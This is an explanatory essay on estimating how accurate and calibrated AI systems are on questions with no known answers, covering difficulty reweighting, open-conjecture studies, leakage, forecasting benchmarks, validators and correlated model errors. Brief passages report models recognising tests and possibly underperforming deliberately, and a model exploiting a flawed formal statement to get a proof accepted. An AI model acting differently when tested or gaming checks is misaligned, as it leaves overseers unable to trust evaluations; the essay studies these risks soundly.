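Suppose our user's system has scored about 84 for months, and the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. She asks it something she can't look up, such as whether a grant from a foreign foundation counts as taxable income. It answers no, with 90% confidence. She may infer that the system is as accurate and well calibrated on questions she can't check as it has been on questions whose answers she knows.

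This inference needs five premises:

1. The system that answers the new question is the one she tested.
2. The marks capture what she needs from an answer.
3. The new questions resemble the test questions in kind and difficulty.
4. The system worked out the test answers and did not simply recall them.
5. The system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

The first premise fails if the provider changes the system after the last run. She can partly guard against this by running the reference set on the day she asks an important question. A fault that affects only a few requests could still spoil that answer, so she should also ask the question again in a new session.

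The second premise fails when a reply matches the key but would still mislead her. For example, a reply might give the right filing deadline but wrongly add that there is no penalty for missing it. She can write keys that cover everything she would act on, but this is harder for a question that nobody has answered, because she may not know what a good answer has to contain.

### Unanswered questions are usually harder

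The third premise causes the most trouble, since questions often remain unanswered because they are hard. Suppose our user has 1,000 questions, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard. The system answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly. She can find the answers to 90% of the easy questions but only 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
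| She can find the answer | 630 | 60 | 90% |
| She can't find the answer | 70 | 240 | 52% |

If she builds her reference set from the first row, she will expect 90% accuracy on the second row and get 52%. She may get little warning from the system's confidence. The confidence of Wang and colleagues' model fell by only about one point for every four points of lost accuracy. At that rate, a system that stated 90% confidence on the first row would still state about 81% on the second.

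She can correct for the different mix by measuring accuracy separately for each group and weighting the groups by their share of the unanswered questions:

accuracy on unanswered questions = Σ_g w_g × a_g

Here w_g is the share of the unanswered questions that belong to group g, and a_g is the system's accuracy on the known questions in that group. Easy questions make up 22.6% of the second row and hard ones 77.4%, so the estimate is 0.226 × 95% + 0.774 × 40%, or 52%.

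The correction makes the estimate much less precise. If she has 100 known questions in the proportions of the first row, only nine are hard, and the corrected estimate depends mostly on those nine. Its standard error is about 13 points, compared with 3 points for the uncorrected 90%.

Reweighting also assumes that the user can tell how hard a question is for the system before she knows the answer. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave the same 200 questions to neuroscientists and to language models. The correlation between question difficulty for people and for models averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models. The user may therefore misjudge which questions are hard for the system.

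Even within a group, questions with known answers may be easier for the system than those without. An evaluator can look up the answer to a hard tax question if the tax office has published guidance on it, but the model has probably trained on the same guidance. If the guidance doesn't cover a question, neither the evaluator nor the model can get the answer from it.

Grouping and reweighting can't help with a group that contains no known questions, because there is no a_g to put in the formula. If a fifth of her unanswered questions belong to such a group and the estimate for the rest is 52%, her overall accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. If all her unanswered questions belong to such a group, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. She could extend a trend from easier questions to harder ones, for example with the Rasch model, but she would have no data to show that the trend continues.

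Someone else knows the answers to many of the questions our user can't answer. She could pick 30 of the 310 at random and pay an accountant to answer them. A random sample represents the whole group, and the accuracy on those 30 would have a standard error of about 9 points. This is the best reply to the objection about likeness, but it works only if an expert can answer whichever questions she draws.

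### One hundred open conjectures

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, which has known answers, but very few of the open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. The two tests also differ in other ways. Bloom chose the open problems for their difficulty, and the model had to write a complete formal proof of each within 72 hours and a $300 budget. It could therefore find a correct argument and still fail because it couldn't formalize it in time.

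Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, examined whether a model's confidence is reliable on such problems. On August 12, 2026, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 50 little-known and 50 moderately well-known open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to pick conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and it gave a probability for each. It then worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the web, software for calculations, and other copies of itself that checked its work.

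The researchers removed 13 problems from the main analysis:

| | Problems |
|---|---|
| On the model's list | 100 |
| Already solved when the model gave its probabilities | −8 |
| Faulty or unclear as stated | −5 |
| Left for the main analysis | 87 |

The model had solved two of the first eight itself while preparing the list, and other mathematicians had published solutions to the remaining six. The model had wrongly listed five of those six as open. People make this mistake too. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the public list didn't mark as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 conjectures marked open, in which an AI system addressed 13, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled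 out such rediscoveries among their model's successes.

The model solved nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its average stated probability was 0.617, so it should have solved about 54.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
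| 0.90 or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have given a better Brier score of 0.25, and stating 10.3% every time would have given 0.093. Subtracting 0.513 from every probability would have lowered the model's Brier score to about 0.087, but nobody could have known how much to subtract until the results were known.

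The AUROC was 0.714, and Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities were useful for ranking the problems. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because five of the nine solutions belong to two families of closely related problems. When the researchers kept related problems together in a bootstrap, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. They also didn't ensure that the model put the same effort into every problem. If it worked longer on those it rated as promising, that could have produced some of the ranking.

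### What the model's choice of problems restricts

The model chose the problems itself, but that doesn't explain its poor calibration. A perfectly calibrated model would have solved about 60% of the problems to which it gave a probability of 0.6, whoever had chosen them. Humanity's Last Exam is different because its organisers kept open-ended questions on the basis that models had got them wrong.

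But the selection limits how far the result extends. Suppose a model considers 10,000 conjectures. It gives a 60% chance of success to 1,000 of them and solves 100, and gives a 5% chance to the other 9,000 and solves 950. Its average probability and its success rate are both 10.5%, so on average it is neither overconfident nor underconfident. If it lists only the conjectures to which it gives at least 50%, though, it will look overconfident by 50 points. Khaitan and colleagues' result therefore applies to conjectures that the model considers promising. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds when it states 10%, or how often it could solve a conjecture that a mathematician brought to it.

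The study also has no matching set of solved conjectures, so it can't show whether a test with known answers would have revealed the same overconfidence. Such a test would need conjectures of similar difficulty whose solutions existed but were unavailable to the model.

All nine solutions have proofs in Lean, which rules out ordinary errors in the steps Lean checks. However, Lean's mathematical library lacks much of the geometry involved. The abstract says the proofs for "a couple of questions" assume some geometric facts, but the appendix lists such assumptions for eight of the nine solutions. If one of those facts were wrong or didn't apply, Lean would still accept the proof.

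A formal proof can also answer the wrong question. One of the excluded conjectures stated that functions satisfying a certain equation must have a simple form. The version used in the study allowed a parameter to be zero, which makes the equation true of every function. The model used this gap to produce a counterexample, which Lean correctly accepted even though it didn't address the intended question. A program that counted accepted proofs would have marked it as a success.

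### Results published after training

The closest practical substitute for an unanswered question is one whose answer the evaluator knows but the model can't have seen, because it was published after the model was trained. Luo and colleagues built such a test, BrainBench, from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each question pairs an original abstract with a version in which the result has been changed. The version whose text is more predictable to the model counts as its choice. On average, the models chose the original 81.4% of the time, and the 171 human experts did so 63.4% of the time.

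The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts. If a model easily predicts a passage that a standard compression program can't shrink much, it has probably memorized the passage. The abstracts didn't show this pattern, while the Gettysburg Address did. But for models whose training data were public, the measure gave similar values for articles inside and outside those data. The measure can apparently detect a text that a model has seen many times, but it could miss an abstract the model has seen once.

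The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have leaked into the training data, than on later ones. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) warns against relying on such comparisons, because earlier and later questions can differ in difficulty and a stated training cutoff doesn't show exactly which documents a model was trained on. Luo and colleagues' best evidence against leakage is that a model trained from scratch on a set of papers that excluded the test abstracts also beat the experts.

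Even without leakage, BrainBench is easier than predicting an experiment that nobody has run. Scientists wrote each abstract after seeing the result, so its background sentences may fit the true result better than the altered one. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which shows that they used the surrounding text, possibly including such hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, so success on it doesn't require reading an abstract the way a scientist would.

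Luo and colleagues call the models "calibrated" because they were right more often when they were more confident. That is discrimination rather than calibration.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two AI research ideas had worked better in experiments. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after the model's training cutoff, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and a version trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 77%. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and marked inconsistent answers wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%. The 52% may therefore reflect some ability, although the researchers describe the models without this training as no better than random guessing.

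They then tested the trained system on 35 research projects that had never appeared publicly, and its accuracy was 63.6%. The drop from 77% could mean that some published results had leaked or that the unpublished projects were less like the training pairs, or it could be due to chance. With about 35 comparisons, the standard error would be 8 points, so even 50% would be within two standard errors.

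An experiment's result can't leak before the experiment is run. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much a proposed change would raise or lower a program's score, then compared the predictions with the actual results for 269 changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction correctly 82% of the time. The actual results explained 49% of the variation in its predictions (R² = 0.49). The model underestimated large changes, predicting a gain of about 1.2 units where the real gain was 2.

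Accuracy varied greatly among the eight tasks, all from past public competitions. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on a task with tables of data and 0.02 on a leaf identification task. An evaluator who had tested it only on the first task would have trusted its almost useless predictions on the second. Both are ordinary machine-learning exercises, so a model's accuracy can differ greatly even between questions that look similar in kind.

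Models can predict the results of new experiments much better when given lessons from earlier ones in the same setting. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, such lessons raised the rank correlation between predictions and results by 0.27. For our user, this suggests that a system's record on familiar tax rules may be of little help in predicting how well it will answer questions about a new one.

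Other researchers have limited leakage by using newly released papers. *BioStudyBench* (2026) used papers first made public after June 2026 and dropped 95 candidates because earlier drafts were already online. It cites evidence that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 with web search predicted 79 newly reported test scores, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual scores. Search engines had not yet indexed the papers, so leaked results are unlikely to explain all of its success.

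An evaluator can also use answers that their discoverers have kept private. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose contributors supplied problems they had solved in their own research but never published. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade.

These methods deal with recall but much less with difficulty, because they only use questions that somebody has managed to answer, usually within a few months or years. An evaluator could instead store a model's answers to open questions now, along with its confidence, and mark them as solutions appear. By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems. But the easier problems will probably be solved first, so early results would overstate the model's accuracy on the rest.

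### Two models with the same score

The fourth premise matters even if the questions are similarly difficult. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked at 20 public tests and found that some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially.

Two models could each get 84 of our user's 100 questions right, one by recalling memorized answers and the other by working them out. She couldn't tell which is which from their scores or their written reasoning, since a model could recall an answer and then write a plausible argument for it.

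One possible test is to give each model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a public arithmetic problem containing the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." A model that completes "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age" has very likely trained on the problem. But the test can miss a model that remembers the answer and can't recite the question.

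Rewording the questions may not help either, since Singh found that models kept their advantage from leaked answers after rewording. An evaluator should instead change a fact so that the correct answer changes. For example, if a question asks whether someone who earns 40,000 a year must register for a tax, the evaluator can raise the income above the threshold. A model that memorized the original answer will tend to repeat it.

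Suppose the memorizing model would get 40% of such altered questions right and the reasoning model 80%. If she asks 20 and sets the pass mark at 13, the memorizing model will pass about 2% of the time and the reasoning model will fail about 3% of the time, so 20 questions are enough to tell the two apart when the difference is this large.

No such test can completely separate recall from reasoning. A model may answer the altered question correctly because it has memorized the general rule or thousands of similar cases. Adamczewski and Bloom make a related point about research, where a new solution may largely recombine known techniques. Our user needs the model's method to work on the questions she will ask. If she wants established facts, such as last year's tax rates, a model that relies on memory may work as well as one that reasons, but it will fail when the rules change or her circumstances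 are unusual.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could answer more carefully than usual, or deliberately do worse. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the transcript came from an evaluation, about each of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how well each model separated the two kinds by AUROC, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (for Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

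Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because they asked the models directly, and a model answering an ordinary question may not consider whether it is being tested. Some of the separation may also come from writing style, since differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. Some evidence doesn't depend on asking the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in each of the six models it studied, using the model's internal numerical states, with an AUROC above 0.7.

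Neither result shows that a model changes its answers when it recognises a test. Our user can check this by asking some questions twice, once on their own and once inside an ordinary request, such as a letter she wants help with. If accuracy is about the same, recognition probably matters little for questions like hers. A bare list of 100 factual questions is probably easy to recognise as a test. Li and colleagues asked models, among other things, whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good response would look like.

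### Why failure says more than success

If unanswered questions are harder than those with known answers, a system's accuracy on the known ones is an upper limit on its accuracy on the unanswered ones. A system that gets 40% of the known questions right will probably get no more than 40% of the unanswered ones right, but one that gets 90% right could score almost anywhere from 0% to 90% on them.

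Suppose our user thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is reliable on her unanswered questions. She sets a pass mark and tests the system on questions with known answers. The table shows how much a pass or a fail should change her estimate under three sets of invented assumptions.

| Test | Reliable systems that pass | Unreliable systems that pass | Chance it is reliable after a pass | After a failure |
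|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Easy questions, many wrong keys | 75% | 47% | 61% | 32% |
| Questions that closely match her own | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

In the first row, a pass raises the chance only from 50% to 61%, because many unreliable systems also pass, but a failure lowers it to 11%. In the third row, a pass is nearly as informative as a failure. The asymmetry therefore comes largely from using easy questions and shrinks as the test becomes more like the intended use.

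The second row shows why a failure also needs checking. A good system can fail because the answer key is wrong, the grader rejects the format of its answer, or it refuses to answer. Failing a question that seems easy to a person may be weaker evidence against a system than it appears, because human and model difficulty were only weakly related on BrainBench. Before our user gives up on a system, she should check which questions it failed and whether they relate to what she wants to ask.

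A model's poor record matters less when someone can check each answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra failed to solve 78 of the 87 conjectures, but a mathematician who verifies one of its nine proofs, including the facts it assumes, doesn't need to trust the model.

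## Judging answers when no answer key exists

Some answers are unknown today but will become known later. If our user asks whether parliament will pass a tax bill by June 30, she can mark the reply on July 1. Other answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but it is easy to check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Her question about the foreign grant may fit neither description. If the published rules don't cover her case, someone who knows tax law will have to judge the answer.

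| The answer | Example | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Will become known | Whether parliament passes a bill by June 30 | Record the reply, wait and score it |
| Can be checked by calculation | The factors of 8,051 | Run the check |
| Needs an expert's judgment | Whether an unusual grant counts as income | Screen out the worst replies and pay an expert to judge the rest |

### Waiting for the outcome

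An evaluator can score a probability forecast with the Brier score once the outcome is known, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about events that have already happened while trying to restrict it to information from before those events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak into such a test.

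Testing a model only on questions with known outcomes can give away the answers. If a researcher in 2025 asks a model a question from 2021, such as whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and says that the outcome is known, the model can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published question set, at least 3.8% of the questions needed no forecasting for this kind of reason, and in another at least 10%.

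Search tools can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and restricted results to pages from before 2020, the engine returned pages about US politics, although the date became strongly linked with politics only in January 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another was old, but the engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. Removing pages that mention later events would not fix that ranking problem.

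A live test avoids these leaks because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but some questions resolve early, which can bias the score. Suppose our user asks about 100 possible rule changes, each with a deadline five years away. The system gives each a probability of 20% and is perfectly calibrated, so 20 of the changes will happen, about four a year. After one year, four questions have resolved as yes, and the other 96 are still open because a no becomes certain only at the deadline. If she scores only those four, the system will seem to have given 20% to events that always happen. She should score a question only after the date by which she could have confirmed either outcome. Here that means waiting for the deadline or choosing shorter deadlines from the start.

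When questions are correlated, an overconfident forecaster can get the best score by luck. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about next year's policies all depend on who wins an election, and two candidates are equally likely to win. A forecaster who gives 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. One who assumes a particular candidate will win, and answers 0% or 100% accordingly, gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 the other half. That averages 0.5, which is twice as bad. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the top model in a large comparison has probably been overconfident and lucky. They recommend testing over several separate periods, so that one election affects only one of them.

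Even with independent questions, a short test can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster with a good deal of random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

In forecasting, too, always stating the average gives good calibration. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is not perfectly calibrated, but it is more useful and has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

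### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench is a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Half its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes or publish forecasts. A program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and conflicts.

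In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Luck could easily explain the difference between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

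The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. To compare them with newer systems, the institute adjusts for how hard each group's questions were. It warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In another live test, however, a tournament from January to April 2026, professional forecasters still beat the bots, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

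ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a model could get a respectable score by repeating the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the figure comes from the institute that runs ForecastBench.

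Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how respectable. ForecastBench reports scores on an index that runs from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on questions of average difficulty. On the market questions, one who always repeated the market price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 when shown it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is only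 partly convincing, since people chose them for their high scores on much the same questions. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the method and data are public.

In the same analysis, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though the forecasts were the same ones they had made in July 2024. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, which rose as harder questions were added. A reader comparing the two published figures could mistake the drop for a decline in the superforecasters' accuracy.

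Our user can use a copier line for her own forecasts. If she gives the system a newspaper article that puts a bill's chances at 70%, she should score both that 70% and the system's forecast, because the system has added something only if its forecast scores better.

### Answers that a computer can check

Sometimes an evaluator can check an answer at once even though nobody knew it before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes the pilot version of a problem set built around this idea, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One asks for a polynomial with a rare kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly test whether a given polynomial has this symmetry, but no known method can find such a polynomial.

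Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test every case, so the model has to supply an algorithm, and the checker runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

When Epoch released the set, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known solutions, but they made little progress on the open problems. A failure is hard to interpret because some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch aimed for problems that their contributors gave at least an 80% chance of having a solution the checker could accept. Epoch removes a problem once someone solves it, since later models could look up the answer. An evaluator can therefore use the set to show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but not to track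 a score over time.

Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures do allow such a score, because every model gets the same problems and the same budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. That test requires proofs in Lean, but Epoch decided against Lean for its 14 problems because the language doesn't yet cover the foundations of many fields, a solution might need concepts that nobody has expressed in it, and models might exploit undiscovered bugs.

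A checked proof can also prove the wrong statement, as happened with one of the 100 conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted. Suppose someone wants to express the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. She writes that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most two apart, but forgets to require the two primes to be different. Then 5 and 5 count as a pair, as do 7 and 7, so the statement is easy to prove from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean will rightly accept the proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

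Lean checks only that each step follows, so a person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. That is usually much less work than checking the proof. Testing the statement on small cases helps, and the pair 5 and 5 would have exposed the mistake immediately. Epoch's custom checkers have the same weakness. Epoch warns that one might accept a solution that falls short of what the contributing mathematician intended, and promises to report such cases.

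Our user can check parts of many answers in the same way, for example by redoing the arithmetic in a tax calculation or looking up a quoted paragraph in the official text. But a correctly quoted paragraph may still be irrelevant to her grant, and only someone who understands the rule can confirm that it applies.

### Screening answers before an expert reads them

Because experts are expensive, evaluators may first screen answers with a validator, a procedure that tries to reject wrong answers without an answer key. The validator is usually another language model instructed to look for errors. How much to trust an answer that passes depends heavily on what share of the answers were right before screening.

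Suppose a system answers 1,000 very hard questions and gets 5% of them right. The validator passes 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Answers | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 950 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 answers that passed are right, or about 30%. In general, if a share r of the answers is right and the validator passes a share s of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, then

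share of passed answers that are right = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Most of the answers that pass are wrong because the validator starts with far more wrong answers than right ones. If it passed every right answer, the share of passing answers that are right would rise only to 34%. If it passed 2% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, that share would rise to 68%. The validator is still useful, since an expert now has 135 answers to read instead of 1,000 and loses only ten of the 50 right ones, but a pass alone is not enough reason to act on an answer.

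In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that have no known answer. They started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept 500. Each had gone without any answer for at least two years and had attracted many readers. Most are about science and mathematics, but some are about history or the identity of a half-remembered novel.

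The researchers needed questions with known answers to measure how well a validator works, so they used Humanity's Last Exam as a stand-in. Their main validator makes three checks. It first predicts the question from the answer and compares that prediction with the real question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check, and an answer must pass every time.

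The table shows results for three of the validators on 500 answers. The share of wrong answers that passed is calculated from the other published figures.

| Validator | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, three repeated checks | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must pass | 25% | 6% | 40% |

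Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost all answers when simply asked whether an answer was correct. The strictest validator did much better, but most of the answers it passed were still wrong, and it rejected three quarters of the correct ones. Some answers marked wrong may have been right, because other researchers later found many errors in the exam's answer key.

Nie and colleagues also report each validator's accuracy, which is misleading because most of the answers were wrong. The strictest validator judged 85% of the answers correctly, but only 13% of the answers were right, so a validator that rejected every answer would have scored 87%. The same problem weakens their argument that models are better at checking hard answers than at finding them. The best model, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. Since no other model answered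 more than 20% of the questions correctly, rejecting every answer would have been correct at least 80% of the time.

On the 500 unanswered questions, the o3 validator passed 75 answers (15%) from o3-pro, the best model in the paper. Across all the models, at least one answer passed on 144 questions. Human reviewers, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of those questions and accepted an answer on ten (11%), well below the 31% on the stand-in. If the validator passed right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, 11% would mean that about 4% of the answers it saw were right. But the reviewers didn't check a random sample. Wrong answers are often easier to refute than right ones are to confirm, so the reviewers probably finished checking more of the wrong ones.

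GPT-5 later got 88 answers past the validator, more than o3-pro. But by June 2026 reviewers had confirmed none of them, while o3-pro had four confirmed answers, according to Stanford University's *About Unsolved Questions*. The number of questions that models had solved was still ten. GPT-5's answers aren't necessarily wrong, since some may be waiting for a reviewer. Still, GPT-5 would rank first by answers passed but ranks sixth by answers confirmed.

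Nie and colleagues warned against using validators to rank models. In their tests on questions with known answers, the ranking changed from one validator to the next. Simple validators also overrated answers from the model they were built on and from other models by the same company.

### When models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require favouritism. A judge that has learned the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark it as correct. The study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% at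 random.

Models from the same company made the same errors more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. Checking one leading chatbot against another therefore helps our user less than she might expect.

In this example, two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. The first column gives the results if their mistakes are independent. The second gives the results if they tend to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

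| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 91% |

In the second column, agreement is still evidence that an answer is right, but an agreed answer is wrong one time in 11 instead of one in 49.

Disagreement can be a useful warning even so. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and recorded how probable it found each token. The measure is

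surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

If the answer is a single token and the second model gives it a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2. At a probability of 0.02, it is 50. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73. The first model's own uncertainty gave 0.59, a little better than chance. Unlike that uncertainty, a second model can sometimes reveal an error that the first model is sure about.

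For some pairs of models answering trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty worked better than this method. All the models tested were small, and the method needs token probabilities. Without them, our user can ask a second chatbot the same question and compare the answers. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that comparing two full answers works better than their measure, though it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

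Averaging many models' answers doesn't remove the errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and combined up to 30 answers from the same model. Combining 30 answers cut the error by 1.7% in the typical case, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if each answer's error had been unbiased and independent.

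The reason is that a model tends to miss a given question in the same direction and by a similar amount every time. For the typical model, 90.6% of the variation in error came from differences between questions, and only the rest from differences between answers to the same question. A standard formula converts this share ρ into the number of independent answers that N answers are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

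With ρ = 0.906, 30 answers from one model were worth only 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, ρ was 0.591, and 30 answers were worth about 1.7.

Letting the models discuss their answers didn't help much either. After three rounds of debate, their estimates were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final round might have taken the models' near-perfect agreement as a sign of accuracy. These were small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the leading systems. Still, Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, which gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear.

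One recent result looks much more encouraging. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye-test charts to four chatbots, each in a fast mode and a thinking mode, and asked which way each letter E was pointing. They used the majority answer as a substitute key and measured how often each of the eight configurations agreed with it. Agreement with the majority correlated almost perfectly with true accuracy (0.998). GPT in fast mode, for example, agreed with the majority 97.2% of the time and was right 97.0% of the time.

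But this mainly shows that the majority was right on nearly every chart, and when it is, agreeing with it is the same as being right. On the chart where every E pointed up, the majority answer was correct by only a small margin. GPT was right about 97% of the time in both modes, while Claude and Gemini in fast mode were never right, and the average over the eight configurations was only about 50%. Claude usually read those letters as pointing down. If a few more configurations had done the same, the substitute key would have been wrong, and chatbots that read the chart more accurately would have scored lower. Wasif and colleagues give the same warning about shared biases.

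If three chatbots have all learned last year's filing deadline, a fourth that knows the new one will look like the unreliable one.

### Contradictions prove an error

Our user can prove one kind of error without a key, another model or an expert. The system gave 90% confidence that her grant wasn't taxable. In a new session, she asks the reverse question, whether the grant is exempt, and the system answers yes with only 60% confidence. Its answers imply a 10% chance that the grant is taxable and a 60% chance that it is exempt. If those are the only two possibilities, the chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 70%.

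At least one of the two probabilities must be wrong, and she can even show that the pair would score badly whatever the truth is. She adds half of the missing 30 points to each, which gives 25% and 75%, and compares the sums of the squared gaps:

| | Stated (10% and 60%) | Adjusted (25% and 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| If the grant is taxable | 1.170 | 1.125 |
| If it is exempt | 0.170 | 0.125 |

The adjusted pair scores better whether or not the grant is taxable, so she knows that the stated probabilities were worse than they had to be. The check also shows that the original 90% depended on how she worded the question, so she shouldn't rely on it, but it can't show whether the grant is taxable.

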